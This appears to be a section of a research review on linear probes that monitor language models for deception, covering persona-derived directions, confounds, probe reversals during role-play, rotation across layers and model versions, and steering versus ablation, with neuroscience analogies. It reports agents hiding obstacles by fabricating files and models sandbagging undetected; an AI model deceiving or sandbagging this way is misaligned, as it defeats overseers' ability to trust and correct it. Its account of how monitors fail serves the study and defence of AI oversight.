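Researchers can also derive the directions from characters that a model plays. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Each character answered the same ten questions about what to disclose at work. They averaged the activations over each character's responses to get one vector per character, subtracted the mean of these vectors from each one, and ran PCA. The first component separated deceptive characters from honest ones, with the model's default assistant near the honest group.

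They then described each response in the test datasets by its coordinates along the first three persona components and trained probes on these three numbers. Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, these probes transferred better than plain probes between most pairs. Some did worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset, as one would expect if the three coordinates leave out cues specific to that dataset.

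Persona coordinates don't remove the confound between deception and instruction, because the deceptive characters are instructed to deceive. Averaging over characters and questions weakens features specific to one prompt, but not those that all the deceptive prompts share, including the instruction to deceive.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method for four larger models and tested it on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that the models had produced themselves. They also added ten characters, of whom four know an answer but deny it and six are honest counterparts. They trained probes on persona components and also used the *persona contrast*, the average vector of the deceptive characters minus that of the honest ones. The table gives the mean AUROC after training on one dataset and testing on the others. For the contrasts,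 training only determines which end counts as deceptive.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 0.732 | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Three components, original characters | 0.639 | 0.476 | 0.760 | 0.863 |
| Three components, with added characters | 0.866 | 0.539 | 0.704 | 0.874 |
| Contrast, original characters | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
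| Contrast, with added characters | 0.916 | 0.453 | 0.810 | 0.921 |

The original persona components beat the plain probe on Mistral and Gemma but lost to it on Llama and Qwen. The extended contrast beat the plain probe on every model except Qwen, where it failed even after Al Zami and colleagues changed the prompts so that the model stayed in character far more often.

The contrast may work for reasons other than representing deception. When Al Zami and colleagues left out one dataset, on denied knowledge, the best method on Llama was a contrast between sycophantic and blunt characters, none of them deceptive. Its mean AUROC was 0.936, compared with 0.917 for the extended deception contrast. To test the benefit of adding characters, they also added more random characters to contrasts between random characters. About one in six of these additions improved the mean AUROC as much as the ten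 new characters had.

At a threshold that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the extended contrast caught 47% of lies on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 14% on Mistral and 2% on Qwen. A plain probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty caught 32%, 28%, 13% and 2%, respectively. But on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, the plain probe had a mean AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.705 for the extended contrast. The extended contrast's mean AUROC rose to 0.799 in a secondary test that kept the models' written reasoning in the transcripts.

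### A knowledge direction for false denials

In the dataset on denied knowledge, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials, while in most of its honest answers it claims to know. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916. The extended contrast gives 0.912.

Al Zami and colleagues held the wording constant by comparing 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The extended contrast's AUROC fell to 0.721, below the 0.733 reached by the best random direction on the same examples. The contrast had apparently been responding to the words of a denial.

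They then built a *knowledge direction* from a small crossed dataset of their own, with 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. Each question appeared with each of two scripted denials. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question. Both kinds have the same replies, so the wording of the reply can't contribute to the direction.

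On the identical denials, the knowledge direction scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, both above the range of scores for random directions. Its score was narrowly above that range for Qwen and within it for Gemma, which had only 34 lies. But a plain probe at the same layer of Llama scored 0.779, not significantly different from the knowledge direction. The lies and honest denials also answer different questions, so the direction may respond to the kind of question instead of the model's knowledge.

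Adding the knowledge direction to the extended contrast barely changed transfer on Llama, improved it on Mistral and reduced it on Gemma. On Qwen, transfer rose to 0.514, still below the plain probe. In the competition, the combination had a mean AUROC of 0.657, worse than the contrast alone.

Al Zami and colleagues also estimated a wording direction by subtracting activations on scripted assertions from those on scripted denials, then removed its component from the knowledge direction. On the identical denials, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.793 to 0.792. On the whole dataset it fell from 0.865 to 0.349, because most of the detector's success there had come from wording. A developer can run this comparison on any detector with little effort. However, a large drop doesn't establish that the removed direction encoded only wording, since lying and denying nearly coincide in these data.

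### A signal shared by six properties

For some properties, the difference between class averages may mostly reflect something shared with other properties. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* examined six properties, including awareness of evaluation, self-assessed ability and perceived risk. For each one, the researchers wrote 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but different openings. For example, one opening says that the model's answer will be scored, and its counterpart presents the question as a casual one from a friend. For each property, they subtracted the average activations for one type of opening from the average for the other, then ran PCA on the six difference vectors. The first component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance, depending on the model. The researchers interpret this component as a signal that the prompt has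 been modified.

That interpretation is doubtful because both prompts in a pair have an added opening, so any response to the modification itself should cancel. A difference in strictness or formality seems more likely, since one opening is sterner than the other in most pairs. A dominant first component also doesn't prove that the six vectors have anything in common. If they were all perpendicular and one was ten times as long as each of the others, the first component's share would still be about 95%. The cosines between the difference vectors would distinguish these cases.

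A shared signal of this kind would resemble the condition-independent component in neural recordings. Both can account for most of the variance without carrying information about the variable of interest, and a researcher can remove either by subtracting an average over conditions. But condition-independent activity is the same in both classes, so it cancels out in the difference between the class averages. A signal that remains in that difference must vary with the label, so it comes from another factor that is confounded with every property.

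Subtracting the average of the six differences would remove this effect, along with anything the properties really do share. For example, being evaluated and facing high stakes may well have related effects on a model. A researcher could instead estimate the effect of strictness separately, using prompts in which strictness varies but the target property does not, and then erase it.

### What nearly perpendicular probe weights prove

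The same study trained a logistic-regression probe for each property. The cosine similarity between any two probes' weights was at most 0.25 in absolute value, and the average was below 0.06. The researchers conclude that the six properties are structurally independent. However, they took each probe from the layer that worked best for its property, and directions at different layers are hard to compare. In Qwen3 14B, the best layer was 18 for the audience's expertise and 4 to 6 for most of the other properties. For two of the five models, every reported probe accuracy is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that the test sets had only seven prompts.

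Even within one layer, two probes with perpendicular weights can read the same property. Suppose two units both carry $s$, each with its own noise. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but both read $s$.

Language models have this kind of redundancy. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful content on Llama 3.1 8B. After they deleted each probe's direction from the activations, new probes trained on what was left were also highly accurate. In the study of truthfulness, each of five mutually perpendicular directions could distinguish true from false across every type of truth tested.

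Nearly parallel weights are just as hard to interpret. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of Shah and colleagues' 55 weight vectors. They interpret this as a dominant direction for harmfulness. But they took the safe examples for every probe from the same collection of ordinary instructions, so the common direction may partly separate that collection from the harmful dataset. The probes' mean accuracy fell from 90% to 65% on new datasets.

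Good demixing also doesn't require perpendicular weights. In the two-unit example, the decoders $(0.6,-0.2)$ and $(-0.2,0.4)$ have a cosine of −0.71, yet each is unaffected by the variable the other decodes.

Perpendicular weights guarantee only that moving an activation along one probe's weights leaves the other probe's score unchanged. When a property actually changes, the activation moves along its encoder axis, which may point elsewhere. The relevant quantity for probe $A$ and property $B$ is therefore

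$$w_A \cdot m_B$$

where $m_B$ is the difference between the average activations with and without $B$. For a probe of evaluation awareness, a researcher could measure this by scoring the prompt pairs written for the other five properties. If the probe ignores those properties, its average score should be about the same for both prompts in a pair.

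## Whether a readout direction stays valid over time

A linear probe's weights stay fixed after training, but the direction in which deception moves the activations may change. It can change as text accumulates during a response or conversation, and from layer to layer while the model processes a single token. It can also change between versions of a model, because fine-tuning alters the computation that produces the activations.

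A monitor that scans a long conversation needs a readout direction that stays valid at every turn. Changes in the direction between layers matter mainly when a developer chooses which layer to read or combines several. Changes between model versions matter whenever a developer updates a model and keeps the old monitor.

### Training a decoder at one time and testing it at another

Neuroscientists check for such changes with *cross-temporal decoding*. They train a separate decoder at each time point and score every decoder on held-out trials at every time point. The scores form a matrix with a row for each training time and a column for each test time.

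*Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*, a 2025 study of people remembering the orientation of a striped pattern, explains how to read the matrix. Accuracy in the diagonal cells, where training and test times match, shows whether the information is present. If the off-diagonal cells are about as accurate, the code is the same at both times. If they are clearly less accurate, the information is there but its code has changed.

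Suppose a monitor has to work at two stages of a conversation. At each stage, deceptive and honest activations differ by three standard deviations, with equal noise in every direction. The table shows how probes perform if the direction of that difference rotates between stages. The pooled probe is trained on equal numbers of examples from each stage.

| Turn between stages | AUROC, same stage | AUROC, other stage | AUROC, pooled probe | Caught by pooled probe at 1% false positives |
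|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 60° | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 61% |
| 90° | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 120° | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 180° | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1% |

The pooled probe points halfway between the two directions. When they are 120 degrees apart, it still ranks cases fairly well, although a probe trained at one stage ranks the other stage's cases backwards. Poor transfer between two stages therefore doesn't rule out a single readout for both. But the detection rate falls much faster than the AUROC, so a pooled probe can have nearly the same AUROC as a specialised one and still miss far more deception.

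### Stable and rotating codes in the brain

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex often fall between the extremes in the table. *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features* (2017) trained decoders on 40-millisecond windows of activity recorded while monkeys saw or remembered a direction of motion. From 240 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, decoding was above chance for nearly every pair of training and test windows, but for many pairs it was worse than when the decoder was trained and tested on the same window.

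The change is larger in the vibration experiment. Bayones and colleagues report that information about the first vibration's frequency lasts through the delay, but that for a given frequency, the population's activity during the vibration correlates only weakly with its activity late in the delay. A decoder fitted to activity during the vibration would therefore be poor at reading out the frequency the monkey remembers seconds later.

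Libby and Buschman (2021) found a possible mechanism for such a rotation in the auditory cortex of mice that heard sequences of sounds. Some neurons kept their preference for a sound as it passed from perception into memory, while others reversed theirs. With one neuron of each kind, a sound would move their activity along $(1,1)$ while the mouse hears it and along $(1,-1)$ while the mouse remembers it. These directions are perpendicular, so new sounds interfere less with the memory of old ones. A pooled decoder would work in both periods by giving weight only to the stable neuron.

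Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded from four monkeys that remembered a location and later looked towards it. The population code changed over the trial, but its *representational geometry*, the pattern of similarities between the activity for different locations, remained stable. A fixed decoder can still fail when the geometry is stable, because rotating all the activity patterns together preserves the distances between them but moves them away from the decoder's axis.

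Murray and colleagues (2017) nevertheless found a stable subspace for memory in the prefrontal cortex. According to Bayones and colleagues, Murray's team averaged each neuron's firing rate over the delay, separately for each remembered stimulus, and ran PCA on these averages. In the resulting subspace, remembered frequencies lay roughly along a line and remembered locations around a ring.

This method finds what remains after averaging over time, so a neuron whose preference reversed halfway through the delay would contribute nothing. Bayones and colleagues point out that the method doesn't explicitly separate the effects of time from those of the stimulus. Even when it finds a stable subspace, activity outside that subspace can therefore still change a lot.

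A readout direction may also fail outside the period used to find it. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* (Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues, 2018) found that the code for a location during the delay was the reverse of the code while the monkey saw the cue. A decoder fitted to the delay would misread the cue period, even though the code was stable within the delay.

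A researcher who knows when the code changes can search for a subspace where the same decoder works before and after the change. In *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing* (2019), monkeys saw a target, waited a second, saw a distracting square and waited another second before looking towards the target's location. The distractor changed the code in the lateral prefrontal cortex. An optimisation algorithm searched for a subspace in which activity from the two delays was as similar as possible while still carrying the memory. Decoders trained in that subspace at one time worked about equally well throughout both delays. Their accuracy was 68.3%, only slightly below the 69.8% reached in the full space. But the algorithm used data from both delays, and the method doesn't ensure that the subspace would remain stable after a different kind of interruption.

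Demixed PCA can show both stable and changing codes for the same variable. Bayones and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys compared the rhythms of two vibrations. Demixed PCA showed that information about the first rhythm occupied two nearly perpendicular subspaces in the premotor cortex, one persistent and one transitory. A persistent subspace would be the natural place to monitor a property that has to be readable throughout a conversation.

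### Drift across days

Neural codes also change between sessions, which neuroscientists call *representational drift*. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) examined recordings from mice that ran a virtual maze for many days. The relationship between single neurons and behaviour kept changing long after the mice had learned the task. One proposed explanation for the mice's stable behaviour is that activity drifts mostly in directions that don't affect downstream neurons. A change $c$ in activity doesn't affect a linear readout with weights $\theta$ if $\theta\cdot c = 0$.

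Drift can affect some variables more than others. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* (2024) trained classifiers on the first day of five-day experiments and tested them on the following days. The codes for the animal's surroundings and the trial's outcome were the most stable, and the code for its choice of movement was less stable. Even within the same population of neurons, a stable readout of one variable did not guarantee a stable readout of another. If a truth probe still works after a model update, a developer shouldn't assume that a probe for evaluation awareness does too.

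A readout can also adapt to drift. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, compare drift that builds up through many small changes with drift that happens in abrupt jumps, each affecting a smaller group of cells. An adaptive readout can use a simple form of inference to stay more stable when drift is abrupt. The drift they measured in two areas of the cortex did not fit a *Gaussian random walk*, the standard model of many small changes.

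### Factuality directions that reverse during a conversation

A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, but earlier text affects every later activation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how this affects a factuality probe, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, balanced so that "yes" was correct as often as "no", and presented each question with both answers. They then trained a logistic-regression probe on the residual stream at the answer token to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For each question, they subtracted the incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's score, then added up the differences to get the probe's *margin*. The margin is negative when the probe tends to score incorrect answers higher than correct ones.

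They trained their first probe only on questions with no earlier conversation. They then tested it after telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's margin shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

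Lampinen and colleagues recognised that this first probe might be tracking the behaviour the model was supposed to produce, another case of the compliance confound. They therefore crossed truth with the instruction by adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, and used the new probe for the remaining experiments.

They then replayed two conversations to the model as though it had taken part in them. In one, from an earlier publication, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In the other, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table gives the share of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly.

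| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe's margin similarly stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. So the probe ranked the answers to those questions backwards, even though it had been trained on both ordinary and reversed answers.

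The correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are debatable, and Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its questions are less ambiguous. The reversal appeared in both conversations. It also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so it didn't depend on putting another model's words in Gemma's turns.

The role the model plays seems to affect the probe's output more than the topic does. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the output switched back and forth depending on which side the model was voicing. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes probably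 reflect role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge.

Choosing another layer would not have solved the problem, because factuality became reliably readable around layers 24 to 26 and the reversals were present from there on. Among the smaller Gemma models, the 12-billion-parameter one showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context.

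A single exchange partly undid the reversal. The user asked the model to review the chakra conversation for problems, and the reply criticised the earlier answers. The margin for questions about chakras then moved back towards correct answers but did not become positive. The margin for generic questions fell, which the researchers could not explain, but the model still answered 94.8% of these questions correctly.

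An unsupervised method, *contrast-consistent search*, did no better. It looks for a direction that gives consistent results for opposite answers. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that worked well on generic questions with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, the directions from these runs often did worse than chance, even on some generic questions.

Whether these reversals are errors for a lie detector depends on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues' definition makes no exception for role-play, so under it a monitor built on this probe would wrongly pass false claims about chakras and flag true ones. A developer who wanted to catch only deliberate deception might not count the false claims as lies, but would still not want the monitor to flag the true ones.

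### Why recording the turn doesn't fix a reversal

The earlier formula for two interacting variables describes the problem. Let $s$ be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and let $d$ be +1 late in the conversation and −1 at the start:

$$x = s\,u + d\,v + sd\,w$$

A correct answer moves the activity along $u-w$ early on and along $u+w$ later. A fixed set of weights $\theta$ ranks the answers correctly at both times only if

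$$\theta\cdot u > |\theta\cdot w|$$

If the effect reverses completely, $u$ is zero and no weights can satisfy this condition. If $u$ is not zero, weights that satisfy it may exist even though the original probe reversed.

Adding the turn as a factor in dPCA would show the reversal as a large interaction between truth and turn, but it wouldn't determine which sign a monitor should use, because the sign depends on more than the turn. Suppose a correct answer subtracts 1 from the score late in the conversation for questions about the conversation's topic, and adds 1 in every other case. The table shows what one could infer from the monitor's score at each turn.

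| Questions | Effect of truth early | Effect of truth late |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | +1 | +1 |
| About the conversation's topic | +1 | −1 |
| Average | +1 | 0 |

Late in the conversation, the average effect is zero. Reversing the monitor's sign at that turn would correct its output for questions about the topic but make it wrong for generic ones. In the scripted argument, the correct sign flipped each time the speaker changed.

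To choose the sign, a monitor would need to identify the model's current role and the questions that role affects. Alternatively, researchers could look for another direction along which truth keeps its sign. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probes only on generic questions, so their results don't rule out such a direction. Researchers could test for one by training a probe on topic questions from before and after several such conversations, then scoring it on a new conversation. Jayabahu's game suggests this might work, because a probe trained on both allies and rivals read the truth perfectly where a probe trained only on allies ranked it backwards.

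### Rotation across layers

Unlike Lampinen and colleagues, who followed a direction through a conversation, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed one through a model's layers as it processed a single prompt. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether statements were true or false, instructing it either to answer honestly or to lie. They then subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for each layer and instruction.

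The two directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers. They began to diverge at about layer 9 of 32, became perpendicular, and ended up pointing almost opposite ways. The result held across 156 wordings of the instruction to lie, and also when the system prompt told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

Yang, Chan and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction. A simpler mechanism could give the same cosines. They kept only the trials in which the model followed its instruction, so its answer always matched the truth in honest trials and always contradicted it in lying ones. In the formula above, let $s$ now be the truth of the statement and $d$ the instruction, with +1 for honesty. The product $sd$ is then the answer the model is about to give. If $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular,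 the cosine between the two directions is

$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2}$$

In early layers the model has not yet computed its answer, so the answer signal $w$ is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. As $w$ grows, the cosine falls, reaching 0 when the two signals are equally strong and −0.8 when the answer signal is three times as strong. The truth signal $u$ need not rotate or shrink for this to happen, and a probe trained on both honest and lying prompts could still detect it in the last layers.

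A probe trained only on honest prompts can't separate the truth signal from the answer signal, so it would probably work best in the layers where truth is already readable but the answer signal is still weak. Such a probe only shows whether a statement is true, so to detect lying, a monitor would have to compare the probe's output with the model's answer.

Yang, Chan and colleagues also found the rotation without deception, when the model was asked whether an object was on the left or right from another person's viewpoint. A monitor that treated rotation as a sign of lying would presumably flag such questions. When the model answered wrongly because it lacked factual knowledge, true and false statements were less clearly separated and formed curved patterns, so comparing directions was not very informative.

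They then tried to classify single prompts by how the activations changed across layers. At each layer, they measured the activation along three directions: true versus false, honest versus lying instruction, and successful versus failed lie. A logistic-regression classifier used these measurements to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was 90% accurate, compared with 33% for chance, and 77% accurate on instruction wordings it was not trained on.

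Yang, Chan and colleagues also gave the model roles with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, such as a salesperson on commission. The table shows the classifier's accuracy within and between the two settings.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-based lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 90% | 68% |
| Role-based lies | 76% | 82% |

Training on role-based lies transferred better, as training on spontaneous deception did in Luikham's experiments. The instruction may again be a confound, since the classifier can identify a lying prompt from the instruction alone. Still, reading several layers is a reasonable way to handle a direction that rotates across layers, because the layer of each activation is always known and the monitor can give each layer its own weights. It can't do this for a role in a conversation when that role is unobserved.

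### Reading deception before an agent acts

If a model's activations encode a coming deception in a stable enough way, a monitor could raise an alarm before the model deceives. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before Agent Tells The Lie* with Qwen3 14B working as an agent, using tools over many steps to complete a task. Each task contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agent could report the problem honestly or hide it, for example by fabricating the file, and nothing in the task told it to deceive. Both the training set of 1,500 runs and the test set of 500 were half honest and half deceptive.

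For each run, Li and colleagues identified the first step that revealed whether the agent would be honest, and used only activations from earlier steps. Their detector uses a trained network rather than a linear probe. It averages the activations over steps at every layer, passes the averages through the network and measures whether the output is more similar to the honest or the deceptive training runs.

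They trained eight versions of the detector. One used all the steps before the revealing one, and the others left out between one and seven of the latest steps. AUROC was between 0.849 and 0.904 when they tested each version on data with the same steps left out, and between 0.782 and 0.914 when they tested it on the other seven kinds of data. The latest steps were therefore not essential for predicting deception.

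This matrix is weak evidence for a stable code because its windows overlap. In a run with 15 usable steps, the longest window covers all 15 and the shortest covers the first 8, so more than half of the longer average comes from steps the two windows share. A detector could transfer well between them even if the code changed completely after step 8. Comparing windows with no steps in common, such as steps 1 to 4 and steps 9 to 12, would test stability properly.

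Li and colleagues also applied the trained detectors to the beginning of each run, one step at a time. The mean AUROC was 0.512 after the first step and 0.800 after ten. They interpret this as a signal that builds up as the agent works. But the detectors were trained on averages over longer stretches, so they could also have missed an early signal that was encoded differently. Ruling this out would require a detector trained and tested on the first step alone, which this comparison lacks.

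The detector may also be responding to the agent's situation rather than to a plan to deceive. An agent that has tried three broken tools has a different history from one that has tried a single tool, and some histories may lead to deception more often. Li and colleagues tried to stop the detector from relying on differences between their five types of task, but not on differences between individual tasks. They describe the signal as a predictor of behaviour, not evidence of intent. That may be enough for an early warning if the signal also works for new kinds of task.

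### Changes between model versions

None of these language-model experiments trained a probe on one version of a model and tested it on a later one. There is reason to expect a direction to change somewhat with further training, since Zeng and Wang made a context variable's direction more consistent by training models on their reversal task. Their result doesn't show how far a deception direction would move in an ordinary update, but a developer can measure that directly.

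Measuring whether a readout direction has changed is much easier in a model than in the brain. A model's weights stay fixed between updates, so the developer knows when a change could have happened. The developer can also run the same transcripts through the versions before and after an update and compare the activations entry by entry.

If deception moves the activations by $m$ in the old version and by $m'$ in the new one, the gap between the average scores changes from $\theta\cdot m$ to $\theta\cdot m'$. An update may also move all activations, honest and deceptive, by the same vector $c$, which adds $\theta\cdot c$ to every score.

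The second change doesn't affect AUROC but can make a fixed threshold inaccurate. For example, if a probe separates the classes by three standard deviations, its AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold set for 1% false positives catches 75% of deceptive cases. An update that shifts every score equally leaves the AUROC at 0.98, but raising the scores by one standard deviation increases the false-positive rate to about 9%, and lowering them by the same amount reduces the share of deceptive cases caught to 37%.

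If the probe's scores have shifted but its AUROC hasn't fallen, resetting the threshold fixes the problem and needs only ordinary conversations. If AUROC has fallen, the developer needs labelled examples to find out why. Training a new probe on the new model version's activations can show whether the property is still linearly readable. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, the direction has moved and refitting solves the problem. If both fail, the developer may need a different layer or a different kind of detector.

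A developer can use old transcripts to compare the two versions' activations, but also needs responses from the new version before approving a monitor for use, because the new version may deceive in different ways or situations.

### When to pool, split or refit

Within one version of a model, the simplest choice is a single probe trained on examples pooled from every stage at which the monitor will run, such as early and late turns. The developer can compare its detection rate at each stage with that of a probe trained only on that stage. If the rates are close, the pooled probe is preferable because it learns from all the data and needs only one threshold.

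Separate probes make sense when the pooled probe misses many more cases than they do and the monitor can detect the current stage. The layer is always available, and the monitor can detect markers such as the end of a prompt or the start of a tool call. However, each separate probe has fewer training examples, which matters most for deception, where examples are scarce.

Neither approach works if the direction reverses for a reason the monitor can't detect, as in the conversation about chakras. Refitting on ordinary examples doesn't help either, because the model hasn't changed and the new probe would reverse in the same conversations. The training data would have to include conversations that lead the model to play a role, with each statement labelled by whether it is true, not whether it suits the role. If a probe trained on several of these conversations still fails on a new one, a developer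 should not rely on a linear truth monitor once the model is playing a role.

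## Whether the model uses the direction that the monitor reads

A probe can accurately read a property from a direction that has no effect on the model's behaviour. This is possible because the probe can use any direction along which the activations vary with the label, while later layers respond to only some directions.

Whether the model uses the direction hardly matters for detecting deception in familiar conditions, where a monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies deception. It matters more in new conditions, where a signal that plays no part in producing deception may stop accompanying it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports an AUROC of 0.89 for detecting sandbagging in ordinary tests, but only 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without verbalizing any sign of it. If a model needs a signal to deceive, that signal should be present whenever the model deceives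 in the same way.

### Motor activity that doesn't drive the muscles

Motor cortex is active well before a movement begins, while the muscles are at rest. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014) studied this in monkeys that prepared to reach for a target while holding still. The paper proposed that muscles respond to weighted sums of neural activity, and that the changes during preparation cancel out in those sums.

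Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If planning a reach to the left raises the first rate by 5 and lowers the second by 5, the sum stays the same and the arm doesn't move. But the difference between the rates changes by 10, so an experimenter can read the plan from it. Kaufman and colleagues call activity patterns that leave the sum unchanged *output-null*, and patterns that change it *output-potent*.

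They estimated the weights by regressing muscle activity on neural activity during movement. When they applied these weights to neural activity from the preparation period, the predicted muscle activity was close to zero. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on the paper, objects that regression weights reflect correlations and may not match the real connections. The monkeys also had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen during preparation but not during the reach, so gaze and attention were confounded with the stage of the trial. In earlier experiments without this rule, activity during the delay already pointed in the direction of the coming movement.

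Output-null activity can still affect later output. In the model from *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, activity before a reach must be correct in the directions that affect the future movement but can vary freely in the rest. An activation in a language model can likewise affect later tokens through attention, so an experiment that measures only the next token may miss its effect.

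### Scoring, steering and removal

Researchers can test a direction in three ways. They can score held-out cases along it to see whether it carries information about the property. In *steering*, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing and check whether the behaviour changes. In *removal*, also called ablation, they delete the component of each activation along the direction and check whether the behaviour stops.

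As a simplification, suppose the strength of the behaviour is $r\cdot a$, where $r$ holds the weights with which later layers respond to the activation $a$. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the two interventions change the behaviour by

$$\text{steering: } \alpha\,(r\cdot v), \qquad \text{removal: } -(v\cdot a)(r\cdot v)$$

Removal and steering both have zero effect on the behaviour if $r\cdot v=0$ (the output-null case). If $r\cdot v$ is nonzero, their effects can differ in size, because the researcher chooses the steering strength $\alpha$, while $v\cdot a$ depends on what the model has computed. If $r\cdot v$ is 0.1 and $v\cdot a$ is typically 1, removal changes the behaviour by only 0.1, while steering with $\alpha=20$ changes it by 2. Steering can therefore succeed along a direction that normally contributes little to the behaviour.

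*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) compared the two interventions on an easily measured property, the language a model writes in. At each layer of seven models, Srivastav took the principal component that best separated two languages. Steering along this axis switched the output language in every model family. In Qwen 3.5 2B, it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.3% at layer 18. With equally large pushes, steering along the language axis reduced the share to 0.1%, while steering along a random direction left it at 86.6%.

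Removing the axis from early and middle layers of the same model left the share close to 89%. Removing it had a large effect only at the last layer, where the share fell to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the axis is causally useful but not strictly necessary for choosing a language.

The size of the interventions may explain part of this gap. Removal set each activation's position on the axis to the average over both languages, which moves a typical Chinese activation about halfway to a typical English one. The steering that reached 0.3% moved activations by twice the full distance, about four times as far as removal did.

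### Reading and writing along different axes

The difference between decoder and encoder axes also helps explain why removing a direction that detects a property well can fail to remove the property. The decoder cancels interfering variables, so its direction generally differs from the one along which the model writes the property. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) says that the interfering signals largely determine the direction of a linear model's weights.

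In the two-unit example, $s$ moves the activity along $(2,1)$, $d$ moves it along $(1,3)$, and the decoder for $s$ is $(0.6,-0.2)$. The table shows how each variable affects the activity after three kinds of removal.

| Removal | Effect of $s$ | Effect of $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Component along the decoder | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 3) |
| Component along the encoder | (0, 0) | (−1, 2) |
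| LEACE | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |

Deleting the component along the decoder sets the monitor's score to zero in every case, but 71% of the length of the effect of $s$ remains. Later layers could still respond to it, so the behaviour might continue even if it depends entirely on $s$. Deleting the component along the encoder removes $s$ completely but distorts the effect of $d$. LEACE reads with the decoder and subtracts along the encoder, which removes $s$ without distorting the effect of $d$. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes the same comparison in general terms.

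Steering has a similar problem. Adding the decoder $(0.6,-0.2)$ to an activation has the same effect as raising $s$ by 0.4 and lowering $d$ by 0.2. If the behaviour changes, either variable could be responsible.

### Detecting invented names without controlling the answer

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between reading and steering in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

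The difference of class means separated the questions equally well, but steering along it made the model refuse less often. Galeone and colleagues suggest that it captured differences in the structure of the prompts. They also built two directions from the weights that turn activations into word scores. The detection direction contrasted cautious opening words with confident ones, and the refusal direction contrasted openings of refusals with openings of ordinary answers. The cosine between the two was only 0.12. Removing the detection direction left the model's predicted next token for the Norlandia question essentially unchanged, though this doesn't rule out an effect later in the answer.

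For output format, by contrast, a single direction worked for both detection and control. It distinguished plain JSON from JSON wrapped in code markers, and adding it removed the markers in every test. Steering worked even though the difference of class means for format was nearly perpendicular to this direction, so Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction can't predict whether steering will work.

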